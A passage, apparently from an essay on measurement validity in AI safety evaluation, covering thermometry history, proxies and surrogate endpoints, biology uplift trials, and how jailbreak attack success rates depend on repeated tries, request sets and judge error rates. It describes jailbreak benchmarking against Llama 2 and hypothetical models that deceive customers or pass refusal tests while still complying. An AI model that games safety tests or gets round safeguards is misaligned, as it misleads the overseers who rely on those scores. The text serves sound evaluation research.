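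If we reject operationalism, we have to explain how anyone could discover that a test is wrong when no better test exists. The philosopher Hasok Chang examined how scientists dealt with this problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To check that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, you seem to need a thermometer that you already trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Chang's account, people solved this problem gradually. They started with a rough sense of hot and cold, then built thermoscopes, which showed changes in temperature without a numbered scale, and later thermometers. Each new instrument mostly agreed with what people already believed about heat, but also let them correct some of those beliefs.

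Agreement between different kinds of instrument helped. In 1837, as NYU lecture notes on Chang's book recount, Claude Pouillet used an electrical thermometer to measure the temperature at which mercury freezes and got −40.5 °C. Six alcohol thermometers all agreed to within half a degree. Electric currents and alcohol have little in common, so it would be a strange coincidence if they were all wrong in the same way. (The modern figure is about −38.8 °C, so they agreed with one another rather better than with the truth.)

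Even at temperatures where no trustworthy thermometer worked, people could catch an error by checking it against other things they knew about heat. The eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. When he converted his scale to Fahrenheit, he got 21,877 °F for his air furnace. He also put the melting point of silver at four and a half times the temperature of red heat. The chemist John Frederic Daniell replied that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, as chemists knew from ruining their crucibles, and that the little extra fuel this takes couldn't raise the temperature so much.

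The best reply to the operationalist is that a concept is connected to many things besides its test, and the test's results can conflict with what we know about those things. If a model gets a perfect score for honesty in the same week that it lies to thousands of customers, we should doubt the score. Psychologists have sorted such checks into several kinds of validity evidence. These checks work less well for safety than for temperature because people know much less about what a deceptive model will do than Daniell knew about silver.

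### When people disagree about the harm

Wedgwood and Daniell meant much the same thing by "hot", even though they disagreed about a number. People who argue about fairness often mean different things by the word, which is why Jacobs and Wallach call it an essentially contested construct. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, a 2018 conference paper, argues that Chang's story has a similar limit, because people can standardise the meaning of temperature but not that of quality of life.

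The simplest response is to pick one definition, say why it suits the purpose, and judge the measurement against it. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Anyone can check how well the tool predicts arrests. But the definition includes people arrested for crimes they didn't commit and leaves out people who reoffend without being caught. Evidence that the tool predicts arrests accurately doesn't answer a defendant who objects to that definition.

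When people care about different harms, they can sometimes split the concept and measure each part separately. Wallach and colleagues discuss chatbots that repeat pieces of their training data. To measure this, people have to decide how long a passage must be to count, perhaps 30 tokens (words or parts of words) or 50, and whether a translation counts. Someone worried about privacy wants to count a leaked phone number, which is far shorter than 30 tokens, while a novelist worried about copyright cares more about whole pages, possibly in translation. Two definitions, each with its own number, would suit them better than a single compromise threshold.

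Splitting doesn't help when people disagree about the same harm. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that concepts like poverty have too many aspects for a single metric to capture. They recommend a table of several indices, or different measures for different goals. Gupta and Brown did this on a small scale when they compared their pictures with an even split and with the actual workforce. But a company can advertise whichever number makes it look best, unless someone requires it to publish them all.

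Wallach and colleagues propose involving the people affected while the definition is still being written. That can reveal omissions such as "inspirational", but it won't make everybody agree, so someone still has to decide which objections to accept. I think a single definition is good enough for tracking one model over time, provided everyone can read it, since even its critics can then see what has changed. It is a poor basis for declaring a model fair or safe. Averaging scores from several definitions into one index doesn't settle the disagreement, because people who disagreed about the definitions will then disagree about how to weight them.

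## Proxies: measuring something that stands in for the harm

Even when evaluators have defined a harm precisely, they often can't measure it. They can't give a chatbot to would-be attackers and count the victims to find out whether it helps people start epidemics. Other harms take years to appear, or are hard to separate from everything else happening in society. In these cases, evaluators measure a proxy, as universities did when they checked students for fever instead of infection.

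### Proxy, indicator, cause and predictor

Heavy smokers often have yellow fingers, and people with yellow fingers get lung cancer more often than others. The stain is an indicator of smoking. It is also a predictor of lung cancer, because it helps forecast who will get the disease. But it doesn't cause cancer, so scrubbing it off doesn't change a smoker's risk. Smoking is a cause, so quitting lowers the risk.

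A researcher with no records of who smokes could count stained fingers as a proxy. That could work well for guessing which of two towns has more lung cancer, but it would be useless for judging a health campaign that handed out free soap, because soap can remove the stains without reducing lung cancer.

A proxy only needs to predict a harm to be useful for forecasting it, but it may still be a bad measure of whether an action has reduced the harm. To use it that way, evaluators need to know that the action changes the proxy and the harm together.

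### Three layers between an output and a harm

Weidinger and colleagues propose three layers of evaluation that help show how far a proxy is from the harm. They use misinformation as an example. At the capability layer, evaluators test the AI system and its parts, for instance by counting how many of a model's answers are false. At the human interaction layer, evaluators study whether people believe the false answers, which depends on who the people are and how the application presents them. At the systemic impact layer, evaluators look for effects on society, the economy or the environment, such as a loss of trust in shared sources of news.

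The number of false answers is a proxy for the number of deceived people, which is in turn a proxy for damage to public knowledge. Either proxy can mislead. Suppose model A gives false answers 10% of the time, but its users check what they read and believe only 10% of the false ones. Model B gives false answers 2% of the time, but its users trust it so much that they believe 80% of them. Model A then deceives people in 1% of its answers and model B in 1.6%. A test at the capability layer would make B look five times as safe, although B deceives people more often.

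Weidinger and colleagues found that most existing evaluations were at the capability layer. Developers can run these tests early and repeat them cheaply. Effects on society may not appear until millions of people use a system, and even then they are hard to isolate. The team regards capability tests as an early sign of possible harm that needs supporting evidence from the other layers. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once and use what they learn at one to interpret a proxy at another. For example, a model's energy use is a proxy for environmental damage, but how much damage it indicates depends on the local power grid and the source of the data centre's cooling water.

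### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have decades of experience with proxies that failed. To learn whether a heart drug prolongs life, they may have to follow thousands of patients for years. It is quicker to measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, which stands in for the outcome patients care about.

In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must do. The treatment has to affect the surrogate, and the surrogate has to be related to the real outcome. The most demanding condition is that the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. Once doctors know a patient's surrogate value, finding out which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more about the patient's prospects. In symbols, with T for the true outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment:

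P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Suppose 10% of patients with many irregular heartbeats die within a year, compared with 4% of patients with few. A drug that reduces many irregular heartbeats to few should cut deaths from 10% to 4%, if it has no other effect on survival. But if it also triggers a fatal heart rhythm in 8% of the patients who would have survived, about 12% will die. The surrogate would improve in every patient, but the drug would kill more people than it saved.

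Something like this happened in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die if they had frequent extra heartbeats, and many prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. CAST tested whether the drugs also saved lives. It admitted only patients whose extra beats had already fallen sharply on one of the drugs, so the drugs had already improved the surrogate.

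*Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. The researchers randomly assigned 755 patients to a drug and 743 to a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 on the placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from irregular heart rhythms, but 43 patients on the drugs died that way, compared with 16 on the placebo.

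Extra heartbeats were correlated with death, but doctors had seen this in patients whose extra beats were naturally frequent or rare, and they had very little evidence about patients who had few because of a drug. In many patients, frequent extra beats were partly a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them didn't repair the damage. The drugs also slowed the heart's electrical signals, which can set off other dangerous rhythms.

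Researchers still use surrogates. Regulators accept lower blood pressure as evidence that a new drug works, because many trials of different kinds of drug found fewer strokes along with lower pressure. Few surrogates meet Prentice's condition exactly, but a long record of trials can show that a surrogate comes close enough to meeting it.

AI developers rarely have such a record. A developer might train a model to refuse the dangerous questions in a well-known test and see its score improve. If the model still answers the same questions in a longer, friendlier conversation, the danger remains despite the better score.

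### Health spending as a stand-in for health need

A proxy can also be accurate on average but unfair to some of the people it covers. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people's care costs more.

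The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital began automatically considering patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The hospital system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care.

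Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if equally sick patients had the same chance of selection, the share of automatically selected patients who were Black would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group when the researchers trained their own model to predict costs, and 26.7% when they trained it to predict the number of active chronic conditions. They also worked with the software's manufacturer on a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the racial gap in illness at a given score by 84%.

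The cost predictions were good, but using them to predict need was a mistake. A count of chronic conditions is still an imperfect proxy for need, because illnesses go unrecorded in people who never see a doctor. A chatbot company that used complaints as a proxy for harm would have the same problem if some groups of users complained less than others.

### From biology tests to laboratory work

The best test so far of a proxy in AI safety comes from biology. Experts fear that AI systems could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. For years, developers judged that danger largely by how well models answered questions about biology. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

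The harm depends on what people can do with such a model. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as its main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence may not show. To measure uplift, researchers usually assign people at random to work with or without AI, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance.

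*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large uplift on computer-based tasks. In the study, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems from eight tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some worked with several models from the first half of 2025, including o3, and others had only the internet. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The study wasn't fully randomised, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI.

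In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a real laboratory. They ran an eight-week trial for Active Site, a non-profit organisation, in the summer of 2025. They randomly gave 77 of the 153 novices access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to only the internet. The models had their safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked on five harmless tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

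The researchers had chosen completion of the three core tasks as the primary outcome in advance. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A high score on a knowledge test had therefore not led to a visible improvement in what novices could finish.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 completed a common procedure at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck.

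In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Amazon and a consultancy asked 527 non-experts to write plans for hypothetical attacks with four types of weapon. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. In biology, they judged the model's instructions as good as an expert's in 19% of the AI-assisted cases, but the researchers found no material uplift. The researchers did find material uplift for radiological weapons, and the developers retrained the model and retested it. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are a proxy for whether they would have worked.

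| Study | People | Models | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | o1 | Laboratory procedure, first attempt | 3 of 5 with AI, 1 of 5 without |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Leading models of mid-2025 | Three core laboratory tasks | 4 of 77 with AI, 5 of 76 without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Leading models of early to mid-2025 | Computer-based biology problems | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
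| Gupta and colleagues | 527, of whom about a quarter in biology | One unreleased model | Written plans | No material uplift in biology |

### What the null result shows

The laboratory trial had too few successes to prove that AI doesn't help novices, though some people read it that way. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI (roughly 14 successes) and 40% with it (roughly 31). The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, and the two groups had only nine successes between them. With so few successes, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

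The trial's confidence interval runs from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. It excludes a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, use as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. They recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers state in advance the largest effect they could tolerate and then check whether the data exclude anything larger. The trial would reassure a developer who could tolerate a threefold increase, but not one who could tolerate only a doubling.

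The trial also contradicted some specific predictions. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to forecast the result: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI, or about 21 people, would complete the core tasks, but only four did. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were the furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%.

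There were signs of a smaller benefit. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is more a reason to run another trial than a finding.

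It is also unclear why so many participants failed. A common explanation is that they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing rather than reading. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. In one task, participants had to plan on a computer before the practical work. The original records suggested that 56 people with AI had chosen the right materials and that only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage was nearer 41%. Bad advice from the models may therefore have caused many of the failures, although the people with workable plans may also have been more capable.

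This matters because models can improve faster than people's laboratory skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. The trial ended in August 2025, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak warn against relying on inexperience as a safeguard at all, because they believe the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

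The participants also had limited skill with AI. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded a picture for advice. People who used the models more did no better on the only task with enough successes to check. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. A determined attacker with months to practise might get more. But Hong and colleagues supplied a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find.

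### Measuring the person and the system together

Despite these problems, trials measure something closer to the harm than a knowledge test does. Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to measure uplift routinely, and to compare three conditions: people alone, the AI system alone, and people using the system. They define the uplift ratio as

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people alone

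If people alone solve 10% of the problems, the system alone solves 60%, and people with the system solve 40%, then U is 4. Only the system-alone result reveals that people were holding the system back, and that uplift could grow a good deal as they learned to use it.

The ratio is 5 both when success rises from 1% to 5% and when it rises from 15% to 75%, though these are very different in practice. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the system has given people a wholly new ability, but in a small trial it can happen by luck. In the Active Site trial, five people succeeded without AI and four succeeded with it. If each of those five had made one more mistake and failed, the ratio would have been infinite. Reporting both success rates avoids the problem.

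The researchers also disagree about how strict the statistical tests should be. Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant after a strict correction for testing many outcomes, was at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan with AI and when they used AI to revise one. This rule reduces false alarms, but Vaccaro and colleagues point out that missing a real danger is usually worse, and that strict corrections can hide one. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect.

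Trials of that kind are slow. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it was running. METR argues that the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run such trials rather than money, because one widely used biology test cost more to build, an estimated $2.9 million. Developers can, by contrast, rerun a test on every new model within days.

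Trials have other difficulties that a test of the model alone doesn't. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTS & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run such trials. The comparison group may use AI anyway, now that companies build it into search engines and office software. Four of the 76 people in the Active Site trial's internet group admitted to occasionally using it. Models can also change during a study. One interviewee complained that trials measure how well people use AI today, whereas a developer about to release a model wants to know how well they will use it in a few years.

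Studies can avoid the comparison problem by giving every participant AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, gave participants eight hours to make a piece of software run faster using one of two Claude models. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures how much a new model adds over the last one, which is often what developers have to decide about, but not how much either model adds over having no AI.

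Researchers are also trying to improve the cheap proxy. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents real laboratory records and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were good at interpreting earlier experiments but met about 41% of the criteria. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test with 100 routine tasks, many of which use messier material than the charts in published papers. Both tests resemble laboratory work more closely than exam questions do, but they still involve only the model.

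Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using trials to calibrate the tests. Researchers would collect data on several models, work out how uplift changes with test scores, and then estimate a new model's uplift from its scores alone. They would run another trial only as a spot check or when the estimate crossed a limit. The plan is sensible, but so far there are too few comparable trials to carry it out. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes a grant for a related project on how closely test scores track what people can do in a laboratory.

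Even a perfect measure of uplift in laboratory skill would not measure the risk of an epidemic. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely a large human-caused outbreak, deliberate or accidental, would be in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after learning the trial's results. Asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the forecasters put the risk at 0.7%. So they thought a fivefold uplift would roughly double the risk. These forecasts are judgements rather than measurements, and the group had just overestimated the effect of AI, but they show that informed people don't expect harm to rise in proportion to uplift. Estimating the expected damage from uplift also requires assumptions about how many people would try and what would stop them.

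### When a proxy supports a claim about harm

Suppose a developer removes some biology from a model's training data. The model's score on a knowledge test falls from 60% to 30%, and the developer says the model is now less dangerous. To judge this claim, we need to know several things besides whether the scores are accurate.

A proxy must have a plausible link to the harm. A model's lower score on a test of dangerous knowledge protects people only if would-be attackers want the knowledge it lacks, need the model to get it, and can't find it with a search engine or another model.

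The change that lowered the score must also lower the harm, without raising it in some other way. This condition failed in CAST. In the developer's case, the model might have lost the facts in the test but kept the ability to look them up and explain them. It would then be just as useful to an attacker with an internet connection. To find out, the developer could let the model use the internet during the test, or measure what novices can do with its help.

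The relation between proxy and harm should hold for everyone the claim covers. A model that can no longer explain the basics may be of little use to a novice but still very helpful to an expert who already knows them. METR notes that the Active Site trial tested only novices and that trials with expert teams will be much harder to run. A developer with evidence only about novices should limit its claim to them.

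A very low score is good evidence of low uplift, because a model that knows almost nothing about a subject and can't look it up is unlikely to teach anyone much. A high score is weaker evidence of high uplift, as o3's results on virology questions and with novices suggest. Developers used to rely on low scores to rule out danger. METR argues that developers can't do this now that models outperform experts on most of the biology tests, and that they need other evidence.

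Finally, someone must have compared the proxy with the harm, or at least with something closer to it, recently enough for the comparison to still apply. Results from mid-2025 are a poor guide to how a 2026 model's test score relates to what people can do with the model. METR proposes running new trials about every six months, so that developers can use the quick tests in between and find out when those tests have stopped working. The proxy also has to be one that developers haven't trained their models to do well on, because training can break the connection between the proxy and the harm.

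## What a score counts: attempts, scoring errors and averages

Suppose two laboratories send the same chatbot the same 100 dangerous requests. The first sends each request once and reports that the chatbot complied with 5% of them. The second sends each request 50 times and reports that the chatbot complied at least once with 60% of them. Both figures can be correct, because the laboratories measured different things.

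An estimand is statisticians' term for the exact quantity, in a stated population, that a score estimates. For the first laboratory, it is the share of all such requests that the chatbot would comply with on a single try, and for the second, it is the share the chatbot would comply with at least once in 50 tries. The estimate is the figure a laboratory gets from its 100 requests, and it would usually come closer to the estimand with more requests. The concept is the broader idea people care about, such as the chatbot's safety, and adding requests doesn't make the estimand a better measure of it.

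Safety researchers would call both figures attack success rates. An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a system complies with, according to a judge. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as harmful. Researchers use these rates to claim that one model is safer than another, or that one method of getting round safeguards works better than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of these claims are unsound, either because the scores are meant to estimate different quantities or because they estimate them badly.

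Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem with a drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. Doctors want to know about future patients, so the estimands are the survival rates among everyone who might take each treatment. Survival rates leave out side effects and cost, which also affect whether the new drug is better. No competent researcher would compare two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one, but the paper shows that AI researchers do something similar.

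### One try or 392

Their main example is Huang and colleagues' comparison of two methods for getting round the safeguards of Meta's model Llama 2. Huang and colleagues' own method scored 89% and the rival method 31%. The model gave one answer to each request when tested with the rival method, but 392 when tested with Huang and colleagues' method, eight under each of 49 settings. A program then picked the answer of the 392 that looked most harmful, and the judge assessed that one.

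If a single try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that K independent tries all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself K times, so

chance of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

A method that works once in a hundred tries (p = 0.01) would succeed at least once on about 98% of requests if it had 392 tries at each (K = 392). Huang and colleagues' method may still be better, but their comparison can't show it. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have given the rival method 392 tries as well.

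The formula holds for one request at a time, and applying it to an average over different requests can give the wrong answer. For example, if model A complies with each of 100 requests 20% of the time, while model B always complies with 20 of them and never with the other 80, both have a one-try rate of 20%. Over 49 tries, model A's rate rises to almost 100% and model B's stays at 20%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this when they collected 49 answers to each request under each setting. The one-try rate stayed at about 20% under most settings. The best-of-49 rate rose under settings that made the answers more varied, because more requests then had a small chance of success instead of practically none. In another experiment, they asked a smaller version of Llama 2 each unaltered question 50 times and got a best-of-50 rate of 83%. An earlier study had reported 88% for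 the best of 17 dedicated methods against that model, though with a different judge. Researchers who report a best-of-50 score for a new method should therefore show that the method beats plain repetition.

The number of tries can also reverse a ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested two methods on one model. The first scored 64% with up to 25 tries per request, and the second scored 32% with one. When both had up to five tries, the first scored 16% and the second 66%. Nguyen and colleagues had also changed how the first method organised its search, so the number of tries may explain only part of the reversal.

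The one-try rate is appropriate for studying people who ask something once, and a best-of-many rate for studying a determined attacker. According to *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), testers who try each prompt three times or fewer underestimate how often a model fails in repeated use. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing the success rate for a range of numbers of tries.

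Evaluators who save every answer can estimate success rates for different numbers of tries without running a new experiment for each. Suppose 2 of 100 saved answers to a request are harmful. If ten of the 100 are picked at random, the chance that at least one is harmful is 19%, which is the estimated success rate over ten tries. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes this method and one of its limitations. If none of the 100 answers is harmful, the estimate is zero for any number of tries, but the true rate may be higher. A model that complies 1% of the time would give 100 harmless answers in a row about 37% of the time.

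### "Harmful" requests that break no rule

The quantity a score estimates also depends on which requests it covers. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written to break the usage policies of large AI companies, ten in each of 16 categories. Models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests, depending on the model, even when nobody tried to get round the safeguards. The rates reached 80% to 94% in some categories.

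Many of the requests turned out to be innocuous, so the models were not necessarily very unsafe. In the adult content category, one request asked for tips on using adult dating apps and another asked how paid subscriptions on adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in the political category with the policy that OpenAI probably had at the time, which banned campaign material aimed at specific demographic groups. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy in one case and clearly not break it in two. The other seven were borderline, often because they began with "Can you" and so could be read as asking only what the model was able to do. Llama 3 responded to one request for help with political campaign posts only by asking for more details.

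Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban. But a model that helpfully answered all ten requests would score 100%, even though only one of its answers would clearly break the policy. Extra attempts wouldn't fix this, and neither would a judge that always recognised when a model had answered.

Even when every request is harmful, differences between categories may also reflect how the requests were worded. If a model complies with 40% of the requests about hate speech and 10% of those about crime, it may be more willing to help with hate speech, or the test's designers may have written blunter requests about crime that were easier to recognise and refuse.

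### When the judge makes mistakes

Evaluators can't read millions of answers, so they usually leave the judging to a program. Its errors are of two kinds, and each has its own rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags as harmful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it also flags. If a is the true share of harmful answers, the judge flags TPR × a of all answers correctly and FPR × (1 − a) by mistake. The score we should expect is the sum:

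expected score = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores from the same judge. In their example, half of each system's answers are harmful, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers from each system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
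| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 380 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 80 of 500 | 150 of 500 |
| Correct verdicts | 800 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Score | 46% | 60% |

System B looks much more dangerous only because the judge flags its answers more readily. A developer who knew only that the judge was 80% accurate on both systems could not tell that the difference came from the judge.

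Judges misclassify responses from some models more often than those from others. One team found that its judges often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. The team's results for two other Claude models also depended on the judge. A rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku a success rate of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a judge built on ChatGPT gave them 64% and 36%.

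False positives matter most when a model is fairly safe, because nearly all its answers are harmless, so the judge has many chances to flag one wrongly. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are harmful, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05. The expected score is 0.9% + 4.95%, or about 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate. If the developers stopped the model from ever giving a harmful answer, the score would fall only to 5%.

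Repeated tries make this worse, because a single false alarm is enough to count a request as a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with an FPR of 1% would wrongly count 39.5% of requests as successes over 50 tries, if its errors were independent and every answer were harmless. They also asked an older Llama 2 model 50 unaltered requests 100 times each. A simple judge that looked for refusal phrases found at least one success for every request. A language model following written criteria found at least one for 50% of the requests, and one of the researchers, reading the answers informally, put the figure at about 42%. Some answers without a refusal were incoherent. Still, the model had complied with none of the requests when asked only once, so the repeated tries did reveal a real problem.

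Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six of the judges that researchers use against human labels on two sets of answers. The best judge agreed with people on 92% of one set and 95% of the other, although its designers had also created one of the sets. Agreement alone can mislead. Another judge agreed with people on 85.5% of the second set, but 257 of that set's 330 answers came from unsuccessful jailbreaks, so a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 78%. Mu's figures imply that this other judge flagged 85 answers, 30 of them wrongly.

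*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much lower accuracy. On 6,642 answers that people had labelled, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on average. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported success rate, which made up to 10,000 tries per request, fell to the lowest once the researchers discounted false alarms. But people had labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. They also counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply but gave information that wouldn't work, while some judges are designed not to count such answers. The result is good evidence that judges struggle with difficult answers, but it doesn't mean that half of all their verdicts are wrong.

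Asking several judges to vote doesn't reliably solve the problem, because judges can share the same weakness. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Judges can also err in opposite directions. *UDHRBench* (2026) used language models to judge human rights violations. Three of the models (Grok, Gemini and Fanar) missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while another did the reverse.

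Random errors do less damage to rankings. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) randomly flipped some of the judge's labels in 1,000 simulations, and the ranking of models hardly changed. The paper adds that this doesn't rule out systematic bias, the kind of error that raised System B's score above System A's.

### Correcting for known errors

If evaluators know a judge's error rates, they can rearrange the formula for the expected score to find the true rate:

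a = (score − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For System A, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5. For System B, it gives (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5. The statisticians Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces its use from estimating the prevalence of a condition to correcting AI judges' scores.

To find the judge's error rates, evaluators need people to label some of the answers it has assessed. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for models that process speech, people labelled 500 answers. The judge had flagged 183 of the 186 they considered unsafe (a TPR of 98.4%) and 43 of the 314 they considered safe (an FPR of 13.7%). If the judge flagged 30% of another model's answers, the corrected rate would be about 19%.

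If the judge flagged only 10% of that model's answers, the corrected rate would be −4%, which is impossible. Evaluators would normally report it as zero, but they should also question whether the error rates apply to this model. A judge that wrongly flags 13.7% of safe answers should flag at least about that share of any model's answers, allowing for chance.

The correction also adds uncertainty, because the error rates are estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Suppose evaluators estimated System B's error rates from 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers. The interval for its corrected rate of 50% would run from about 41% to 59%, even if the judge had assessed an unlimited number of answers. The evaluators would need more human labels to narrow it.

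A poor judge makes the correction nearly useless. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires the TPR to be higher than the FPR, so the judge has to do better than guessing. If the TPR is 0.55 and the FPR is 0.50, evaluators divide by the difference, 0.05, so a one-point change in the score moves the corrected rate by 20 points.

Reusing error rates from another model can make the result worse. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), evaluators can do this only if they assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models. If someone corrected System B's score of 60% with System A's error rates, they would get (0.60 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60, or 73%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected score. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend checking the judge separately for each model and each method of attack, which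 takes more work but is necessary for comparing models.

### Averaging grades of severity

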